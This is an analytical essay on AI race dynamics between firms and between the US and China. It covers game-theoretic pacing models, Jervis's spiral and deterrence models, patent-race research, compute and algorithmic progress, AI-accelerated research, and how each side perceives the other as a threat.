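*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A firm that slows from top speed to the speed of safety research gives up a fraction 1 − g of its progress. If it slows down alone, it loses (1 − g)α in profit growth. If both firms slow down together, each loses only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress reduces its profit less.

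Whether the firms slow down depends on how these two losses compare with the rate of disaster that racing brings. If that rate is below the smaller loss, the firms cannot keep to a safe pace. If it is above the larger loss, endless racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not. If it is between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and although both firms prefer pacing, neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two losses are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, because the firms then have less progress to give up. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down more readily.

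A firm that hides its progress can race for a while before its rival notices. With the same figures, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.75, pacing survives only if progress stays hidden for no more than 0.27 time units in the model. If the disaster rate is 0.9, the limit rises to 0.61, and at 1 or above pacing can survive any delay. Where pacing depends on how soon rivals notice progress, firms could therefore gain from letting outside evaluators watch their internal work. The paper's example is METR, which tests AI models.

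Some AI executives say they would accept restraint if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would call for a pause if he knew all his rivals would join, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Players in an assurance game have these preferences, but such statements don't commit the executives to anything, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like its rivals to pause.

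In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask how quickly rivals need to learn of each other's decisions. In their model, two firms develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, development never goes beyond the point at which a firm would stop even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

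When news arrives more slowly, the first firm to stop loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, if one unit of time is a year, endless racing becomes an equilibrium once the average delay in news exceeds 15 years. The delay can be this long because the example assumes a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing.

Distrust makes the limit much tighter. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, the firms can still agree to stop together, though endless racing is also an equilibrium. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if the delay is less than about seven months. Moderately fast news does harm here because each firm is tempted to keep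 racing until it confirms that the other has stopped. Partial monitoring could therefore be worse than very little, although the exact range depends on the figures in the example.

Governments can see a data centre much more easily than they can tell what it is being used for. They could count Soviet missile launchers from satellite photographs in 1961, but a photograph of a data centre does not show whether it is training a more capable model or serving customers.

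### Spirals and deterrence

In most of these models, each side knows the other's payoffs. Real governments have to guess them, and Jervis described two opposite ways of guessing wrong in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, both sides mainly want security but mistake each other's precautions for aggression, so firmness provokes the rival when conciliation would calm it. In the deterrence model, an ambitious state mistakes restraint for weakness, so concessions invite it to demand more when firmness would have stopped it. In both models, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, states bring on war with policies that they wrongly expect to make the other side comply. Jervis's essay *War and Misperception*, as summarized on adambrown.info, links the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second.

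In the worked example, a spiral is an assurance game in which each side wrongly believes that the other is determined to race, so reassurance can end it. In the deterrence model, the rival will race against anyone who holds back, so reassurance only gives it a lead. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare separates the spiral model from a case in which two states understand each other perfectly and still escalate, because they really are competing for security. That case is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and better information would not end it.

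Jervis advised people who disagree about policy to ask what the adversary could do that would support one view or the other. For AI, the two models predict different behaviour:

| What to look for | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| One side makes a costly and visible cut | The rival slows down too, after a delay | The rival keeps going and uses the opening |
| One side builds faster or adds restrictions | The rival speeds up | The rival gives way |
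| The rival draws level | It eases off | It tries to pull ahead |
| Private records of the rival's decisions | Fear of attack or domination | Talk of an opportunity or a weak opponent |

A frightened state and an ambitious one would both try to catch up with a rival, so it is hard to tell them apart while they are behind. What they do after drawing level is a better test. The Soviet Union kept building ICBMs well beyond the American number, which fits the deterrence model better. But the United States also had hundreds of missiles on submarines, so Soviet planners may not have felt ahead. If China is still behind in AI, as most American officials assume, it has not yet faced this test.

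Mixed signals make China's reactions harder to interpret. Amodei's essay also called for limits on chip sales to China, so Beijing's angry response to it does not show that China would exploit an American slowdown. A clearer test would be for the United States to give something up in a way China can verify, without adding a new restriction. If China did not respond to several such steps, the case for the spiral model would be much weaker.

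### When a laggard gives up

Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s found that a competitor that falls behind may quit instead of trying harder, which runs against the loop. Suppose that two firms compete for a prize of 100, which only the winner gets, and that finishing costs each of them 60. One firm alone would earn 40, but two evenly matched firms would each expect to lose 10. If one of them gets a small head start, then later in the race it might have 50 left to spend and a 60 percent chance of winning, so it would expect to gain 10 by continuing. Its rival, with 55 left to spend and a 40 percent chance, would expect to lose 15 and drop out, or never enter if it could foresee this.

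Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, showed that the winner of such a race often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. In Richardson's terms, k falls to zero on both sides once one side is clearly ahead.

The result depends on the leader being able to stay ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that a follower drops out if it has no hope of becoming the favourite, even if it has a fair chance of winning. It keeps going if it might leapfrog the leader, either through an early breakthrough in a race with several stages or by working unobserved and catching up before the leader can respond. When leapfrogging is possible, firms compete hard while they are close, and one gives up only when the gap grows large.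 Hidden progress therefore keeps laggards in the race, as well as making restraint harder to sustain.

Evidence from outside economic theory is mixed. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players made the most effort when they were tied and the least when they were behind. They also invested more after gaining knowledge that had spilled over in the previous round. In the race to sequence the human genome, by contrast, the initial underdog, the company Celera Genomics, completed a draft first. It did so even though the publicly funded Human Genome Project sped up its work and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 when Celera entered in 1998. Doraszelski (2003) uses this case to argue that existing models of research races could not explain how such rivals behave.

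Several features of AI keep laggards in the race. Second place can be worth a lot, because customers buy from more than one company. In the example above, a prize of 30 for finishing second would raise the laggard's expected winnings from 40 to 58, which is more than the 55 it still has to spend, so it would stay in. A laggard can also overtake the leader, as Google's recovery with Gemini 3 shows. It can learn from published research, or by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

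A state may keep racing even if it expects to lose. Suppose that defeat would reduce its payoff by 50 whether or not it had raced. Quitting then gives it −50, while continuing gives 40 − 30 − 55 = −45. The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model is even more willing to keep racing, because racing costs it no money and only adds to the risk of a catastrophe. The patent-race models, by contrast, include the money spent but leave out the danger to a state that loses.

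Discouragement is therefore most likely among companies that depend on outside investors, have no other large source of income and are too far behind to take the lead with their next model. It would spread to stronger companies if the cost of each new model rose faster than the revenue of second-place companies, or if AI systems sped up AI research so much that a small lead kept growing. A discouraged government might stop trying to match the leader but could still try to slow the leader down by sabotage or force.

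## Whether more spending buys faster progress

More spending buys more capable AI, but with diminishing returns, and the results can take years to appear. Better training methods have probably contributed at least as much to recent progress as larger training runs have.

### From a dollar to a model

Most of the money goes on chips. The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), Colossus's 200,000 chips and related hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 American households. The paper puts the cost of the data centre itself at about $10 billion per gigawatt, which would add about $3 billion for a site of that size.

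Each year between 2019 and 2025, the hardware cost of the leading systems grew 1.9-fold and their performance grew 2.5-fold, so a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before. Roughly 30 percent of the growth in performance came from cheaper computing, and the rest came from larger budgets.

A company then divides its compute between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. The final training run takes less than people often assume. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative budget in which 64 percent of a company's compute goes to research and training that improve capabilities, and 19 percent goes to serving customers.

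Each step takes time:

| Step | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Build a new chip factory | 2 to 4 years |
| Build a data centre and connect it to power | 1 to 3 years |
| Install and test the chips | A few months |
| Train a large model | About 3 months in 2025 |
| Test and release the model | 2 to 3 months |

The last figure fits what Anthropic has disclosed about its own models. Its best unreleased model scored 175.8 on its internal capability index in August 2026 and 181.8 in September, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's strongest released model in early December, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so the September model had still not been released more than two months later.

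Even a company that buys chips from existing factories needs roughly two to four years to get from deciding to build a data centre to releasing a model. A model that came out in late 2026 therefore probably ran on data centres approved in 2024 or earlier. The wait can be shorter if the company rents existing capacity or reuses a building. xAI set up the first half of Colossus in 122 days by using an existing factory building.

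### What the delays do to the loop

Suppose a company sees a rival's new model, orders a data centre and releases its own model two years later. If the rival then does the same, and each response is twice as large as the one before, spending grows by 41 percent a year. Alphabet planned to roughly double its capex in one year, so reactions to finished models are probably too slow to explain growth that fast. If rivalry does explain it, companies must be reacting to each other's announcements and to forecasts of what rivals will build.

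Delays also make overshooting more likely. Once a company has signed contracts for chips and power, new capacity keeps arriving even if its rival has stumbled or its customers have lost interest. In the worked example of Richardson's equations with k = 0.45, the two sides no longer settle at steady levels if reaction and restraint both lag by more than about 1.65 years. A new data centre usually takes longer than that to produce a model. However, some restraints on AI spending act at once, because a company runs short of cash or electricity while it is building. This makes the loop more stable.

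### How fast compute and capability are growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI. Total computing capacity has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

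To measure capability, Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A team led by Anson Ho described the method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty gets about half the marks. The team fitted these numbers to about 40 tests and 200 models. Because the tests overlap, the index can compare models that never took the same one, although developers can still tune their models to do well on tests.

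Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Another measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI reports that its growth also sped up, by about 40 percent in October 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) found that the abilities models need for AI research were still improving fast and had become harder to measure.

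Compute and capability have therefore both grown quickly, but sales of computing power surged in 2023 and then grew more slowly, while progress in capability sped up in 2024. This could mean that compute matters little, or that the chips of 2023 produced the models of 2024 and 2025, as we would expect given the delays. Epoch AI points to a third possible explanation, the arrival of reasoning models, which roughly coincided with the speed-up. Developers train these models to work through a problem in steps before answering.

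Pilz and colleagues describe a "reinforcing cycle" in which investment paid for better infrastructure, better infrastructure produced more capable AI, and more capable AI attracted more users and further investment. Their data cover hardware, cost and power but not capability or revenue, so they measured only the first step and inferred the others. The cycle depends on customers and investors, and would work for a company without any rivals.

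### Better methods

Developers can also make progress by getting more out of the same compute. Ho's team estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If these effects multiply, a year's progress is equivalent to a 26-fold increase in compute, with better methods accounting for about 55 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives algorithms a larger share, perhaps 60 to 80 percent.

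In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further, arguing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's "most" could exclude the largest and strongest Claude models, such as Fable.

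Kaplan's comparisons of older models are harder to dismiss. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet that were nearly equal after pretraining scored 130, 133 and 140. A company that put all its money into larger pretraining runs would have missed these gains. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, though, so the examples show that how a company uses its compute matters, not that compute is unimportant.

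Compute and methods are also hard to separate, because many new methods work better at larger scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the designs it replaced grows as developers use more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 calculations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using better algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale they would have been only 2.5 times as efficient, and the rest of the apparent gain came from using more compute.

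Finding new methods takes compute as well, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan accordingly still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the number of researchers stays the same, doubling their compute makes software progress 37 percent faster, and ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as fast. These figures rest on exponents that are assumed rather than measured, but they reasonably illustrate premise 1. More spending still speeds up progress when algorithms are the main driver, though with diminishing returns. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also models algorithmic progress as depending partly on investment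 in compute. If that is right, building compute more slowly would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

### How followers catch up cheaply

The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Yet the best Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trail the leading American models by only months. In a test by Epoch AI, one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

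Falling compute requirements can explain much of this. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute can match today's best model in about 13 months. Requirements may fall faster for followers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, which would cut the wait to between six and eight months. A commenter on the post objected that this estimate depends heavily on a few inefficient models such as Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of compute to make up for weak algorithms. National totals are also only a rough guide to the compute any single company can use.

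Distillation is another way to catch up. The follower sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning, a model has to discover good solutions by trial and error, and most attempts may fail. A distilled model starts from solutions the stronger model has already found, so the leader has in effect paid for the search.

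In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a mid-sized model. It trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and another on answers from R1, its own much larger model. The first copy solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, and the second solved about 73 percent. Training on another model's answers is called distillation, and companies can also do it with a competitor's model through its public service. US agencies accuse several Chinese companies of doing this.

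A follower that uses distillation, training its model on a stronger model's answers, still needs a good starting model and enough compute to train it. Distillation also does little to help the follower surpass the stronger model, and the leader can limit distillation by hiding its model's reasoning or keeping its best models private.

Cheap catch-up has two opposite effects on the loop. A rival that can imitate the leader does not need to match its spending, which lowers k. But the lead that money buys lasts only months, so the leader has to keep spending to stay ahead.

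### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress can also speed up further progress inside a company, when AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Staff from METR, which tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth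 in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". When METR included other companies' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

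A simpler explanation may be that Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from the same training method. The pseudonymous forum writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so if this explanation is right, the doubling was a single step and gives no reason to expect another.

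If AI is the main cause, its effect on research work must be much larger than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, so it would have to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

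By Tadepalli's formula, researchers would need 5.3 times as much labour to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, but only 3 times as much if their compute also doubled. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, and that counting this extra compute would reduce AI's share of the speed-up from 80 percent to less than half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than a record of what it did, but it shows how the loop inside the company could depend on spending.

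AI systems that do research also run on chips, so a company can increase its research labour by buying compute instead of hiring people. If AI did all the research and its labour grew in proportion to compute, the two exponents in the formula would add up to 1. Ten times the compute would then make software progress ten times as fast, instead of 2.8 times as fast. Labour could also grow faster than the stock of chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. With AI doing all the research, Premise 1 would be much stronger and a rival's data centres would be more alarming.

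Progress might even keep speeding up without any new chips. Davidson defines r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does the research, better algorithms provide more research labour. If r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Nobody outside the companies has the data to estimate r well. Simple estimates are also too high because of the effect of scale on new methods, though Davidson thinks only slightly. A high r would make progress less dependent on further capital spending, but a company with more chips would still start with more AI researchers.

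### Chips, power and local opposition

Chip factories take years to build, so in the short run companies compete for a nearly fixed supply of chips. A company that pays more can get a larger share, but some of the extra money only raises prices. Spending can therefore speed up one company's progress while slowing another's. Serving customers also uses chips that could go to research. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which makes it more expensive for companies to reserve compute for research.

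Over a longer period, Pilz and colleagues expect power to be a tighter limit than chips. If past trends continue, the largest system in 2030 will have about two million chips, which they think manufacturers could supply. It will need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Developers could spread the work over several sites, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4.5, but they would still need the same total amount of power.

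Local opposition is growing too. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents elsewhere objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B, an American news site.

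The votes are an example of a balancing loop, since more construction produces more opposition, but the loop has probably been weak so far. Most American towns held no such vote, and a company that one town rejects can apply to another. Moving a project still takes time and money, especially if the new site lacks a power connection. Because data centres take so long to build, the votes will have little effect on the models of 2027 but could matter more for those of 2029.

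## How a rival's progress comes to be seen as a threat

Threat perception is a decision-maker's belief about what a rival can do and intends to do, which may be wrong on either point. American officials have good evidence that Chinese AI is strong, but much weaker evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI. Chinese officials can read public American statements about winning the race, but these don't reliably predict what the US government will do.

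### Why AI is easy to misjudge

American intelligence agencies could settle the argument over the missile gap by counting launchers, but nothing in AI is as simple to count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that tests of AI capability are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing, so two governments may disagree about which of them is ahead. Counting a rival's chips helps, but an outsider also has to know how good they are. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the analyst Chris McGuire argues that total computing power is what matters, because a country can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them.

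Developers also keep their strongest models private, sometimes for months. This can hide a lead about as large as the gap between American and Chinese models that analysts are trying to measure.

Armed forces and businesses can use the same chips and even the same AI models, so a foreign planner cannot safely assume that any large data centre is purely civilian. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that when the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, a Pentagon system helped planners select more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. The system ran on Palantir software and Anthropic's Claude, which is also an ordinary commercial product. China's doctrine of "civil–military fusion" formalises the ties between its companies and its armed forces, and Altiorem's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* warns that such ties increase distrust between countries.

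Planners who are unsure about a rival's progress tend to prepare for the worst, which can be sensible. Suppose a rival's breakthrough would cost an unprepared country $100 billion, and preparing costs $5 billion and prevents the loss. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a breakthrough is above 5 percent, so a government may spend heavily even if it thinks the chance is only 10 percent. Its rival sees the spending but cannot tell whether the government is protecting itself or trying to get ahead. If the rival then speeds up its own work, a breakthrough becomes more likely, and the first government will believe it was right to worry.

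### What rivals can see

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Rough scale, from buildings and power supply | Which chips are inside, and whether they train models or serve customers |
| Test results | How released models compare on particular tasks | Whether developers tuned the models to the tests |
| Released models | The minimum a developer can do | What the developer is holding back |
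| Official plans | What a government wants to encourage | Whether anyone carries the plan out |
| Founders' statements | What a company hopes to build, or wants investors to believe | Whether it has the money and chips |

Data centres are the hardest of these to hide, yet published estimates of China's total capacity differ 15-fold, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). Several of the largest owners have never listed on a stock exchange, and most primary sources are in Chinese. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 sites and estimated China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

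Estimates of spending also differ. For 2025, UBS put capital spending by China's leading internet companies at about $57 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check*. Bank of America thought AI capital spending across all of China might reach $98 billion, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. The two banks were counting different things, but someone who saw only one figure could form a very different picture of China from someone who saw only the other.

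### China's 2017 AI plan

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan quickly caused alarm in the United States. According to Transformer, the think tank CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen wrote in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the United States faced a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

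The goal was real, but many Americans read too much into it. A speaker on the podcast Computer Says Maybe said that these Americans took the plan as evidence of a long Chinese campaign for technological domination, even though its implementation was far from centralised or smooth. The speaker blamed a shortage of independent AI experts and of Americans who knew China at first hand.

Americans who took the goal seriously were largely right about the outcome. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) rated China's AI models as equal to those of the G7 countries and their partners. But the plan may be only partly responsible. DeepSeek, the company that did most to change foreign opinion of Chinese AI, relied on money from a hedge fund's stock trading, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026).

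The plan may have been partly a response to Western progress. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in a match in China two months before the plan appeared.

Washington was still alarmed in 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans. The commission recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter government controls on exporting chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, and one of the officials behind them had served on the commission. But by 2021 the commission also had China's actual progress to consider, so the plan was probably one influence among several.

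### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. It did about as well on mathematics tests as OpenAI's o1, which had come out in preview four months earlier. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model behind R1, cost only about $5.6 million. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors worried that developers would need fewer chips.

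DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was plausible for what it covered, but it left out earlier research and experiments, as the company's own report on V3 stated. Commentators who compared it with the entire budgets of American companies made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was. However, the technical progress was real. According to Caixin Global's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026), DeepSeek's emergence helped narrow the gap between Chinese developers and their foreign rivals.

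People in Washington used R1 to support positions they already held. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Trump had promised to revoke the order during his campaign and did so on the day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have been the reason. Supporters of chip controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who had said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and that the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips. A speaker read out the passage at a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand. Opponents of the controls could reply that scarcity had taught Chinese companies to manage with less. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) similarly treats China's compute-efficient models as innovation under constraint.

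R1 left Americans more worried about losing their lead, but they disagreed about what to do. Within two months, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

In China, DeepSeek's R1 was a source of national pride, according to Goldman Sachs. ChatGPT was not available there, and DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded across all age groups. Investors also became more enthusiastic, and in January 2026 two other Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong.

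### Who promoted the race story

If companies profit from American fear of China, their warnings are weak evidence of how dangerous China is. *When the Chips Are Down*, by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim (2026), traces how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to promote its policies. Liu's article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on the paper and compares what companies and investors said about China with the contracts, rules and investments they wanted. It also follows the movement of money and staff between industry, think tanks and government.

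In the early years, companies cited competition with China to seek lighter regulation and military contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training models, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, a claim that is hard to reconcile with any total that includes private companies' spending. Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion during this period, and Scale won one worth $249 million.

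After the release of ChatGPT, officials in the Biden administration increasingly believed that AGI could come soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of data centres and power to beat China. He may well have believed his argument, but he also stood to gain if it persuaded others, because shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

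Under Trump, a different group of companies and investors gained influence, and several officials doubted that AGI was near. Sacks defined winning the AI race as having a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Anthropic and Nvidia drew opposite conclusions from the race, and each company's position suited its business. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world.

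Legislators often shared the companies' assumptions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

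This research is good evidence about who promoted the story and who stood to gain, but it doesn't show how afraid officials in Washington would have been if the companies had kept quiet. American military planners had their own reasons to watch China, and the government imposed export controls that Nvidia opposed. Liu also accepts that some advocates of the race story are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

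Ó hÉigeartaigh made a bolder claim in an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but that the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West and does not match how China describes its own AI development. In his view, the real AGI race is between companies, most of them American.

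He also warned that the story could be self-fulfilling. In one worked example of an assurance game, restraint is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 43 percent likely to show it too. If American talk of dominance cut China's estimate of that chance from 60 percent to 30 percent, China would start racing, as some Americans had warned it would, even though American capability had not changed.

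Rendall and colleagues share this worry, as do the contributors to a Cambridge University collection covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The evidence for it is thin so far. The complaint from the 2025 Shanghai conference suggests that American rhetoric weakens Chinese advocates of caution, but not that it has changed the Chinese government's plans.

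### Is China racing to AGI?

China's main AI policies focus on using the technology. The government's AI+ Initiative aims for more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads this wording as cautious, and notes that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". But the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had already called for attention to the development of general AI in April 2023.

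Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Liu that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. The government has not moved to gather the country's compute into one project, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was running several races, for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world.

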